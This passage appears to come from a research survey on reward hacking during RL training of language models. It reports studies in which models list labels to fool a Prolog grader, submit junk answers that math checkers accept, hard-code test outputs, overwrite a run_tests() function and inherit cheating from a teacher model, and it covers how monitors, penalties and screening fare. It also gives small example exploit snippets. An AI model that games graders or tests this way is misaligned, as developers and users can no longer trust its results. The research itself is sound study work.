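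They trained six open models with GRPO for one epoch, using 3,609 questions about a set of stories and articles (QuALITY) or the same number of general knowledge questions (TriviaQA). Each question got 8 rollouts. From a correct rollout, GPT-4.1-mini extracted a false statement and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. Atmakuru and Goyal put these questions to saved versions of the model from across the run and calculated

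memorization score = average recall after the rollout − recall just before it

where recall is the share of questions on which the model picks the false statement. It rose by 4.83 points on average. For false statements from held-out questions, which the run never trained on, it rose by 0.17 points.

Another comparison links the rise to reward. Recall of false statements from rollouts with wrong final answers mostly stayed flat or fell, with changes between −3.0 and +1.2 points, so writing a false statement during training was not enough to strengthen it. The rise was also larger on hard questions, where each success gets a larger advantage.

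Models learned false statements about equally strongly whether or not they went on to retract them, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. The learning effect lasted through a second epoch, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point. An estimated 25% to 55% of the sentences in correct rollouts contained a false statement, so a single epoch could reinforce many false statements.

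These statements did nothing to earn the reward, so they are not exploits. But they show that an update can strengthen specific content after a single visit to a task, so a large pool cannot fully prevent it. An unsound shortcut in a rewarded program could be strengthened in the same way, and more easily, because it would cause the reward.

The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the multiple-choice test measures a preference among given options. A model that picks a false statement from a list might never write it on its own. Atmakuru and Goyal partly address this by showing that, after the update, the model was also much more likely to generate the statement in response to the original question. Shuffling the options changed the scores very little, and 98% of the 200 TriviaQA statements checked by hand were false.

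The options also limit what the test can show. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternatives, and the true answer was among them in only 39 of the 200 TriviaQA questions checked, so in most cases the model was choosing among false statements. On those 39 questions, the model chose the truth less often over the epoch, falling from 27 times to 15, and chose the original false statement more often, rising from 8 times to 14. When one option was replaced with "None of the above", models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after the rewarded rollout.

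Recall was also high just before the rollout, when models picked the false statement 61% to 80% of the time on QuALITY and 35% to 48% on TriviaQA, compared with 25% for random guessing. Training mostly strengthened mistakes that the models were already inclined to make. On QuALITY, some of the increase came before the rollout. For statements that Qwen3-8B produced in the last eighth of the run, recall was 62.8% at the start of training, 78.4% just before that last eighth and 85.1% at the end. The earlier rise may come from training on other questions, or may appear because a policy tends to write statements it has already come to favour.

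## Models that learn the blind spots of one grader

A model can learn an exploit that works across many tasks without repeating any one of them. Two groups of researchers observed this during training, one with logic puzzles and one with mathematics problems. Both detected it by scoring the same outputs with a second grader.

### A list of labels in place of a rule

The logic puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues introduced in *SLR* (2025). Each puzzle describes a set of trains, gives the direction of each one, and asks for the shortest rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. A small puzzle of this kind might look like this:

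| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | one short red, one long blue | east |
| train1 | one long red | east |
| train2 | one short blue | west |
| train3 | one long green | west |

The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Models write their answers in Prolog, a logic programming language:

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

A model could instead submit a list of the eastbound trains:

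eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).

The grader combines the submission with the facts about the trains, then checks that Prolog can prove "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound train. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, so the list doesn't need to mention train2 or train3. Both answers pass, although the list would be useless for classifying a fifth train.

The list also breaks the instructions, since the prompt asks for a rule that starts with "eastbound(Train) :-" and uses only the predicates defined in the prompt. The grader checks only the labels, not the form of the answer. *SLR* nevertheless describes the grader as a perfect symbolic judge, so this flaw was easy to miss.

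### Grading again with new names

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents isomorphic perturbation testing, a method for detecting such lists. The model answers once, and software grades that answer twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same. An answer that passes the first grading and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

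Suppose the copy renames train0 to t7 and its red car to c4. The rule about red cars contains no names, so Prolog can still prove that t7 is eastbound with the same steps. The list mentions only train0 and train1, which no longer exist, so Prolog can't use it to prove that any train is eastbound.

Renaming only catches answers that depend on names. In the example above, "a train goes east if it has a long blue car or a long red car" also fits all four trains. It describes each eastbound train separately without stating what they share, yet it would pass both gradings. To catch such answers, a grader would need to test them on new trains labelled by the hidden rule. SLR-Bench could supply these trains because its software stores the rule behind every puzzle.

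### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. Accuracy here means the share of answers that pass the renamed version.

| Model | RLVR, according to the paper | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy, hardest tier | Shortcuts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 9.4 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 13.1 | 44% | 83 |
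| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 4.9 | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 1.2 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 6.2 | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 14.6 | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 16.0 | 2% | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 17.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | no | 1.5–3.5 | 2–7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat | presumed not | 2.7 | 14% | 0 |
| Four GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 models | presumed not | 0.3–0.4 | 0–2% | 0 |

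Shortcuts were much more common on hard puzzles. GPT-5 nano took almost three quarters of the shortcuts, but the pattern holds for the other models too, which took 4 in the two easier tiers and 128 in the two harder ones. This fits the earlier finding by Lyu and colleagues that junk answers became common on hard mathematics problems but not on easy ones.

At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced both more honest solutions and more shortcuts. Shortcuts made up none of its failures at low effort, about 10% at medium effort and about 40% at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that the model may use some of the extra computation to find ways around the task. Another possibility is that when the model reasons for longer, it runs out of honest ideas and falls back on a shortcut.

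Some shortcuts were plain lists, and others were written as rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains one specific car, or another specific car, and so on through the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues see this as a possible sign that training also rewards hiding the shortcut. But the prompt requires an answer in rule form, so the model may just have been following the format.

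### Whether RLVR is the cause

Helff and colleagues conclude from comparing models that the shortcut is specific to RLVR-trained models. The comparison supports this only weakly, because which of OpenAI's models had RLVR is presumed, and two of the three Olmo models had RLVR but took no shortcuts.

The models differ in how much they reason as well as in how they were trained. Every model that took a shortcut generated at least 4.9 million tokens over the benchmark, and no model in the "no RLVR" group generated more than 3.5 million. GPT-5 mini took 83 shortcuts at high effort and none at low effort, with the same weights. The models without RLVR may therefore have avoided the shortcut because they reasoned less.

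The Ministral models are an especially poor control group. *Ministral 3* (2026), the developer's own report, describes Instruct models trained without GRPO and Reasoning models trained with GRPO on mathematics and code. Helff and colleagues call the models they tested reasoning models without RLVR, but don't say which kind they used. If they used the Reasoning models, the label is wrong and these are three more RLVR-trained models with no shortcuts. Many of the Ministral answers were also not valid Prolog. The 14B model wrote valid answers to 50% of the puzzles and solved about 47%, so it hardly ever wrote valid answers that didn't solve the puzzle, including shortcuts.

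The two 32B Olmo models are a closer comparison, since Olmo 3.1 was made by extending the Olmo 3 run from about 0.9 to 2.8 visits per task. Shortcuts rose from 0 to 13 in 1,000, which Helff and colleagues attribute to the additional optimization. The extension added both training time and repetition, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Olmo 3.1 was also less accurate on the easiest puzzles, at 81% against 99% for Olmo 3, so its behaviour on this benchmark had changed in other ways.

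A training experiment by Helff and colleagues provides much stronger evidence. They took the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoint from just before RLVR and trained two copies on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward from the original grader and the other from the grader that renames the objects. The two runs were otherwise identical, with a maximum reward of 10.

In training with the original grader, scores under both graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the original grader's score kept rising while the renaming grader's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In training with the renaming grader, the two scores stayed together throughout.

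Training against the flawed grader therefore caused the shortcut, at least in this model. Both copies had RLVR, but only one learned to list labels, so the decisive difference was the flaw in the grader. The experiment can't show where GPT-5 nano picked up the habit, because OpenAI has not published the graders it trained on. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that RLVR explains why models guess and check their way to answers on science benchmarks, but presents this as a conjecture that still needs a controlled training run.

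Neither grader detects answers that describe each train by its attributes, so the second copy may not always have found the general rule, even though its small gap shows that it did not rely on names.

### How soon the list appeared

The policy seems to have learned the shortcut before it had seen most puzzles twice. Helff and colleagues followed the default Olmo 3 settings. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, a model page from the same laboratory in Darmstadt, lists these as 64 tasks per step with 8 rollouts each. SLR-Bench has about 18,000 training puzzles. If the run used all of them and kept the default batch size, it had drawn puzzles about 16,000 times by step 250, an average of 0.9 visits per puzzle. The true average may be somewhat higher, because the Olmo system replaces tasks on which every rollout earns the same reward.

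By then the policy had produced about 128,000 rollouts, and any of them could have used the same shortcut. The method of making lists works across puzzles, even though each list is useful for only one. This makes the method a shared exploit, although each answer looks as specific to its puzzle as a memorized one.

### How mathematics checkers go wrong

The SLR-Bench grader accepted answers that it should have rejected. Rule-based graders for mathematics mostly make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgements as the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

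Over 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected correct ones. For example, they rejected 45° when the answer key had π/4, and the written-out formula for "n choose 4" when the key used the symbol. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, averaged between 86% and 93% over four datasets. On a broader dataset with questions from subjects such as physics and finance, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

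Such rejections push a policy towards formats the software can read, which is a fairly harmless way to fit a grader, but they also waste correct solutions. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve more problems with complicated answers. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker, can still fail on problems with several answers. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to compare, and either kind of checker can handle simple numerical answers.

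A model-based checker is a language model that decides whether an answer matches the answer key. Huang and colleagues checked each answer with rules first and gave the model only those that the rules rejected, much as Senghaas and colleagues did for INTELLECT-3. The model can therefore recover correct answers that the rules wrongly rejected, but it cannot reject answers that the rules accepted. Every wrong answer that the model accepts becomes a new way to earn reward.

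Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepscaleR mathematics dataset. The model's best average on six benchmarks was 57.3 with an untrained 1.5B checker (a small DeepSeek reasoning model) and 55.0 with rules alone.

### Junk answers that a trained checker accepted

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small checker on about 20,000 examples in which its judgement matched GPT-4o's. The checker became better at classifying answers. They trained a policy against it and, at each saved checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 sampled training problems. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped but GPT-4o's score did not, and benchmark accuracy later collapsed.

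The policy had started to give two kinds of junk answer, single symbols such as "{" and long strings of random characters. On one problem, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only an opening brace. In its written reasoning, the checker supplied the missing number itself, treating the brace as {0.3}, a set containing 0.3, and concluded that this was equivalent to the answer key. When the policy submitted a random string on a problem whose key was 2039191, the checker declared the two equivalent without giving a reason.

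The same checker failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the training reward and GPT-4o's score diverged at about step 400. The policy's best benchmark average in that run was 55.5, below the 58.7 it reached with rules alone. On the broader science questions, the scores diverged after about 200 steps, and the best result on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, was 35.9, below the model's score of 36.4 before training.

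Each step of the DeepscaleR run used 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, so by step 450 the policy had trained on about 460,000 problems, counting repeats. DeepscaleR contains roughly 40,000 problems, so the policy had seen each one about 11 times on average. Tan and colleagues still saw no significant overfitting at 25 repetitions.

### Accuracy and resistance to attack

A classification test measures a checker's errors on answers that models already write. The expected reward for a policy on problem Q is

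Σ π(y | Q) × a(y, Q)

where the sum runs over possible answers y, π is the policy's probability of writing the answer, and a is the probability that the grader accepts it. Training changes π and moves it towards answers with a high a, however rare they were in the test.

Suppose a checker accepts "{" 30% of the time, and ordinary models give that answer once in 100,000 attempts. A test on 8,000 of their responses would probably miss this error. But a policy that solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts would earn six times as much reward by writing "{" every time.

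To measure this weakness directly, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of junk answer on about 471 problems. These included stray symbols, random text and statements such as "the answer is correct". In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct. Precision and recall cover only ordinary answers that the rules had already rejected.

| Checker | Precision / recall | Junk accepted, average | Exploitation in training |
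|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, untrained | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | none seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | from about step 450 |
| general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | none reported |
| xVerify, 3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | none by step 550 |

Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek checker more accurate on ordinary answers but easier to exploit with junk. The gain in accuracy was small on DeepscaleR when the checker was combined with the rules. Recall rose from 0.968 to 0.973, while precision fell from 0.986 to 0.983.

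Fine-tuning may not be the whole reason for the difference. Huang and colleagues also gave the trained checkers a longer prompt that included the original question, so the two DeepSeek checkers differed in both training and prompt. Results on the junk test also did not cleanly predict what happened in training. The untrained checker accepted random text 20.8% of the time and the fine-tuned one only 10.6%, yet the policy learned to write random text only for the fine-tuned checker. The untrained checker accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. With one run for each checker, the weakness the policy found may also have been a matter of chance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching graders for flaws before training. Such a search can find real defects, but these results suggest that a policy may still exploit a flaw with a low acceptance rate.

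xVerify gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and Huang and colleagues take this as the reason for its resistance. In a run with the 3B version, the training reward never exceeded GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004. Reasoning before a verdict does give junk text an opportunity to mislead the checker, as the {0.3} example shows. But both xVerify models in the test came from the same developers and the same kind of training data. Some large models that do write out their reasoning were also hard to exploit: Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the junk answers. Its mathematics version accepted 12.0%, so size alone is not enough.

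*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper, found that a more accurate grader did help. It studied training on medical and science questions, with language models checking each response against a list of criteria. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of reference models 76% to 82% of the time, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92% of the time. Training against the weaker grader produced large gains in reward that mostly did not carry over to the panel's scores. The stronger grader reduced this problem but did not remove it.

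*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that models mostly exploited a few recurring grading errors, such as giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion. Even a strong grader did not prevent exploitation when the criteria left out important faults.

All these comparisons depend on the reference grader, which can have its own blind spots. If GPT-4o shares some of the smaller checkers' blind spots, the measured gap would be too small. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks where a program can compute the exact reward for both the decision and the reasons given for it. The researchers built seven graders, each with one deliberate flaw, so that they could measure exploitation in individual rollouts.

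### New tasks under the same grader

Replacing the tasks would probably not have removed either exploit. Listing labels earns full reward on any SLR-Bench puzzle, and the policy learned to do it during what was probably its first pass through the pool, when nearly every puzzle was new to it anyway. GPT-5 nano still listed labels on 368 of the benchmark's test puzzles, even though they use different rules from the training puzzles.

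The junk answers worked across different problems, though not on all of them. Huang and colleagues tested the same few patterns on hundreds of problems, and policies trained on three datasets all learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker. The checker would have accepted the junk at about the same rate on new problems from similar sources.

Changing the difficulty of the tasks might have had more effect. GPT-5 mini at high effort took one shortcut on the 500 easier puzzles and 82 on the 500 harder ones. A pool with more puzzles that the policy can solve honestly could delay the exploit by shrinking its advantage, but the list would still earn reward on the harder puzzles. In the Darmstadt experiment, renaming the trains and cars before grading removed that reward on every puzzle, with no change to the task pool.

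## Coding runs in which models hard-code test outputs

A coding grader usually runs the submitted program on a fixed list of inputs and compares the results with stored outputs. A program can pass such a list without solving the problem. The function below should count the vowels in a word:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"banana": 3, "queue": 4, "sky": 0}
    return answers.get(word, 0)
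```

If the tests use only those three words, the function passes, even though it returns 0 for "apple". Adding tests does not rule out hard-coding, because a longer table can cover any finite list. In practice, hard-coding depends on whether the policy can reproduce the expected outputs and how much code it needs to store them.

The tests of well-known benchmarks can accept wrong programs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 11 of the tasks, at least one patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, this happened on 28 or 29 tasks, depending on the run. One of the patches assigned the required variables only for the file names that appear in the test. Both models had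 seen the tests and part of the official fix, so these figures don't measure how often a policy would find such a patch.

### Shown tests and hidden tests

When the prompt shows the tests, the policy can copy them into its program the first time it sees a problem. Copying works on any problem with visible tests, so it is a shared exploit, like the label lists in the logic puzzles, and a larger task pool does little to prevent it. The exploit earns reward if the grader runs only the visible tests, as in one of the LeetCode environments that Deng and colleagues used. It can also earn reward if the grader gives partial credit.

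Hidden tests are much harder to hard-code. The policy has access to neither their inputs nor their outputs, so it could learn them only from the reward over repeated attempts. Suppose a problem has 20 hidden tests with yes-or-no answers, and only a program that passes all 20 earns a reward. A program that guesses every answer at random passes with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The 1,000-task pool in the earlier illustration gave the policy 512 attempts per task, so its chance of at least one success on such a problem would be about 0.05%.

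Hard-coding test outputs can be easier when one constant is right for every hidden test, as in the counting task whose answer was always 0. Partial credit can also make it easier, because a program that always answers "yes" may already earn about half the reward, and later visits to the task can reinforce small improvements.

There is very little evidence that policies learn hidden tests in this way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing special cases for them. These experiments used finished models, so they don't show what a policy might learn from months of reward or from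 many attempts at the same problem.

The closest evidence from training comes from mathematics, where Llama seems to have learned many incorrect answer keys after training on each problem 15 or 16 times. But each key was a single answer that the model already tended to give, while a hidden test suite may contain dozens of inputs and outputs.

Rajan also examined successful attempts by coding agents that developers had used as training data for another model. The developers kept an attempt only if its patch passed the task's tests. Of 873 such patches, a reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One skipped the exact path that the test checks, and another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. These patches are fitted to particular tests, but they are not evidence of learning through repeated reward, because the audit covers one attempt per task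 and an agent in a code repository may be able to read the tests or find answers in the repository's history.

### Cheating that came from a teacher model

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a small amount of cheating in a model's earlier training data affects later reinforcement learning. Its tasks come from the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another with the test. It returns edited versions of both. The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A second check, not used in training, compares the answer with the original numbers and target. A rollout counts as cheating if it passes the returned test but fails this check.

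In one example, the target was 57 and the model could only find an expression equal to 175, so it changed the target to 175. A model can also cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

When Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. They then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the returned test, as developers often do, so about 190 of the 15,599 remaining solutions (1.2%) contained cheating.

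Right after fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then ran for five epochs on 4,000 new problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated without the fine-tuning, cheated in 80% to 90% of rollouts at their peak and in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

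The rise began within 100 steps. With a batch size of 32, the policy had trained on at most 3,200 problems by then, so it was still on its first pass through the pool or had just finished it. The rise therefore did not need repeated training on the same problems to begin.

The share of cheating solutions mattered more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. Models were slowest to start cheating in the 5% runs. Even so, Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% after training on 100 cheating solutions among 2,000, whereas it had stayed below 20% after training on about 190 among 15,599.

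Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from cheating throughout reinforcement learning and led to the highest rate of real solutions, about 78%. Reducing the reward for cheating during training also worked fairly well. Instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating but made the model much worse at solving the problems.

### From edited tests to hard-coded answers

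Khalifa and colleagues next gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and a LeetCode dataset. Each prompt included at most three of the problem's tests, and the rest were hidden. The table gives the cheating rate among programs that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after RL | LeetCode, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
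| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | not given | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Qwen3-8B's HumanEval rate was still 0.03 after fine-tuning, so nearly all of its increase came during reinforcement learning.

In the coding runs, the models cheated by hard-coding the visible answers, rather than by editing the test or the problem as they had in the Countdown runs. In one case, the visible tests checked the largest proper divisor of 3 and of 7. Both answers are 1, and the model submitted a function that always returns 1 and explained in a comment that this was to make the test pass.

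Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. The results support this, but the new problems looked much like the training tasks. The HumanEval prompt again included a solution file, a test file, a request for edited versions of both, and a statement that only passing the test would count. A model might cheat less when a user simply asks for a function.

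To calculate these rates, Khalifa and colleagues had to distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just contain a bug. In one LeetCode problem, the model had to rearrange a list and reduce its numbers so that the list started at 1 and rose by at most 1 at each step. It wrote a sensible general algorithm but forgot to set the first number to 1. The program passed the visible tests because all their lists already contained a 1.

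They therefore had another model, GPT-5-nano, read each program along with both sets of tests. It flagged a program as cheating if the program copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed values chosen to pass them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) provides some support for this approach. On its benchmark, a language-model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only a little.

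GPT-5-nano's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.81. The check is less reassuring for the highest rate in the table, 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval after reinforcement learning. Raw agreement there was 96% but kappa was only 0.65, which is possible only if one of the two labels applied to about 6% of the annotated programs. The annotated sample must therefore have differed from the programs behind the 0.41 rate, perhaps because it included programs that failed the visible tests.

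### Hard-coding that earns nothing

A model may keep hard-coding visible examples even where this no longer earns a reward. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic competition problems. They then read 700 programs that one of these models had written for LiveCodeBench v6, four for each of 175 problems. Sixty contained an exploit pattern. Of these, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four returned a constant or a similarly trivial guess.

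On the benchmark, 59 of the 60 programs with hard-coded outputs failed the hidden tests, and the other passed because it also contained a correct general algorithm. Benchmark scores alone would therefore not have revealed the behaviour. It appeared mainly when the model had no working solution, just as the label lists appeared on hard logic puzzles.

Partial credit during training may explain the hard-coding. A program that compiled earned 5 points times the share of tests it passed. Suppose a problem has 20 training tests, two of which are visible examples. A program that hard-codes those two earns 0.5 points. If the other seven rollouts in its group compile but pass no tests, standard GRPO gives the hard-coded program an advantage of about +2.65. A complete solution in its place would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward.

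The run used about 40,000 problems for 270 steps with a batch size of 512. On average, the policy saw each problem about 3.5 times if the batch size counts problems, or 0.4 times if it counts rollouts. Either way, it had few chances to learn the tests of individual problems. Since it also hard-coded examples on benchmark problems, it had more likely learned a general method of copying examples from the prompt.

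Wu and colleagues report that exploitation appeared in later stages of reinforcement learning. They do not give the same count for the model before that training, so some of it could have come from the teacher models' solutions. In one failed attempt they reproduce, the model runs short of space and writes a program that handles only the sample.

Further training with a stricter grader might not quickly stop a model from hard-coding test outputs, because groups in which every rollout fails would not reduce this behavior.

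DeepCoder, another coding model, was trained with a stricter reward from the start. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, a program earned a reward only if it passed all the sampled tests, partly to keep the model from printing memorized answers to public tests. This removes the credit for hard-coding a few examples, but it also makes errors in the tests more harmful, because one wrong expected output is enough to reject every correct program. When people checked 150 of the synthetic X-Coder problems, 12.7% had incorrect expected outputs, although a later filter removed the most common kind.

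### Overwriting the grader on LeetCode problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, studied an exploit that Qwen3-4B found through reinforcement learning alone. They trained the model on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. They told it in the prompt that a run_tests() function would evaluate its answer, but did not show it the tests or mention a loophole. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, and the model received full reward as long as the replacement raised no error.

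Before training, the model tried the exploit in only 0.09% of its answers. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, or an average of 3.2 visits to each problem. In every run without countermeasures, programs that passed only through the exploit outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 steps. By then, the policy had visited each problem only 1.3 to 1.6 times on average.

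At the starting rate, 256 rollouts contain about 0.23 attempts at the exploit on average. This is close to the rate in the earlier illustration of a shared exploit, which used counts from Lyu and colleagues. The estimated wait there was 900 to 3,100 steps if the rate stayed constant. Here the exploit took over roughly 9 to 39 times sooner, so reinforcement must have raised the rate quickly. The two experiments used different models and graders, and the comparison shows that such counts transfer poorly between settings.

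The finished models also used the exploit on 113 new test problems, where the evaluation function had a randomly chosen name. They cheated in about 79% of answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but overwrote the function anyway. Some replacement functions did nothing, and others checked only a few hard-coded answers or the examples from the problem statement.

Wong and colleagues also tried two versions that showed the first ten tests in the prompt and let the model modify the function containing them. Both led to widespread cheating within 200 steps, but each was run only once. The model sometimes cheated in these versions even before training, so they provide less evidence about how a rare exploit spreads.

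### Penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues tested two ways to stop the exploit, with three runs for each setting. A monitor flagged suspected cheating, and the training system either subtracted a penalty from the reward or, in what they call screening, left the flagged rollouts out of the update.

Both methods worked when the monitor used the full set of tests to identify every exploit. The final cheating rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening, and both groups solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Screening still rewarded programs that solved the problem but also overwrote the function, so this related behavior kept increasing.

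Penalties also worked better than screening when the monitor made mistakes. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was only about 80% accurate during training, yet no penalty run with it resulted in cheating, while one of the three screening runs did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the monitor, two of three screening runs resulted in cheating. Penalties still gave some protection because this monitor caught most of the exploits, but it also flagged many legitimate programs, and training improved coding ability less.

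A penalty can fail even with a fairly accurate monitor. A successful exploit earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for correct formatting, and an honest failure usually earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points. If the monitor catches 90% of exploits, their average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is more than an honest failure earns, so training can still favour cheating on problems the policy can't solve. The exploit spread this way in one run with a 90% accurate monitor. If the monitor catches a share q of exploits, the penalty must exceed 3 ÷ q points to make cheating worse than an honest failure, which is about 3.33 points when q is 90%. A larger penalty also takes more reward away from correct programs that the monitor flags by mistake.

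Wong and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt encourages the exploit and the developers remove that encouragement afterwards. Without the encouragement, some models rarely cheated, while others cheated almost all the time.

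## How task order and exploit rarity change the onset

In the LeetCode runs by Wong, Engels and Nanda, the exploit became more common than honest solutions within about 100 steps. Deng and colleagues studied what makes this happen earlier or later. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems across 325 runs, under 33 combinations of settings, and labelled more than 19 million rollouts. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the grader. If a run never reaches half, they record its last step as the onset.

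### Two loopholes

Most of the runs (305) used 992 problems and the loophole that Wong and colleagues had studied, in which a program can replace the run_tests() function meant to evaluate it. Deng and colleagues counted a rollout as an exploit whenever the replacement was a sham (for example, if it also accepted a program that only returns 0), even if the solution was correct.

The other 20 runs used 950 problems. The prompt showed the examples from the problem statement and asked for minimalist code, and a program earned full reward if it passed those examples, even if it failed the hidden tests. A rollout counted as an exploit only if it passed every example and failed every hidden test. This rule avoids counting ordinary bugs as exploits, but it misses a hard-coded program whose default answer happens to be right on one hidden test, so the measured onset may be somewhat late.

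At 16 problems per step, one pass through the 992 problems takes 62 steps, and one pass through the 950 problems takes about 59. The runs with the first loophole lasted 222 steps on average, or about 3.6 passes. The runs with the second lasted up to 400 steps, or 6.7 passes. Some settings used smaller batches or only part of the pool, so these pass counts don't apply to them.

### Starting rates and chance

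Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploits more often before training doesn't always reach the onset sooner. One starting policy exploited more than another but took much longer to reach the halfway mark.

This seems to conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who could predict the onset of junk answers from each pattern's exposure, meaning how often the policy produced it and how often the grader accepted it. Across 14 onsets, the rank correlation with the onset step was −0.84 for exposure, −0.51 for the starting rate alone, and −0.43 for the acceptance rate alone. But these runs all used the same learning rate and number of rollouts per problem, while Deng and colleagues varied both, along with the order of the problems. The starting rate can predict the onset well within one training recipe and still predict it poorly across recipes.

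Exposure also predicts only which exploit spreads first. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two junk answers, one that the policy wrote more often and one that the grader accepted more often. The first always spread sooner, but in three of the runs the second had replaced it by step 300. Once nearly every rollout in a group contains the first junk answer, a rollout has to score higher than that answer usually does to get a positive advantage.

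The onset also varies by chance. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times with the 4B model, split each recipe's runs randomly in half, and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%, and for one recipe it was 44.5%. Comparing two single runs therefore gives weak evidence that a setting has moved the onset by a fifth or a quarter, and much of the literature on exploits uses one to three runs per setting.

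### How SimHack simulates a run

Running every candidate recipe ten times would be expensive, so Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that leaves out the language model altogether. For each problem it stores three probabilities, that a rollout is correct, an exploit or something else. At each step it draws rollouts for the scheduled problems from these probabilities, works out their advantages, and then updates the probabilities for every problem in the pool:

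Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) × Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

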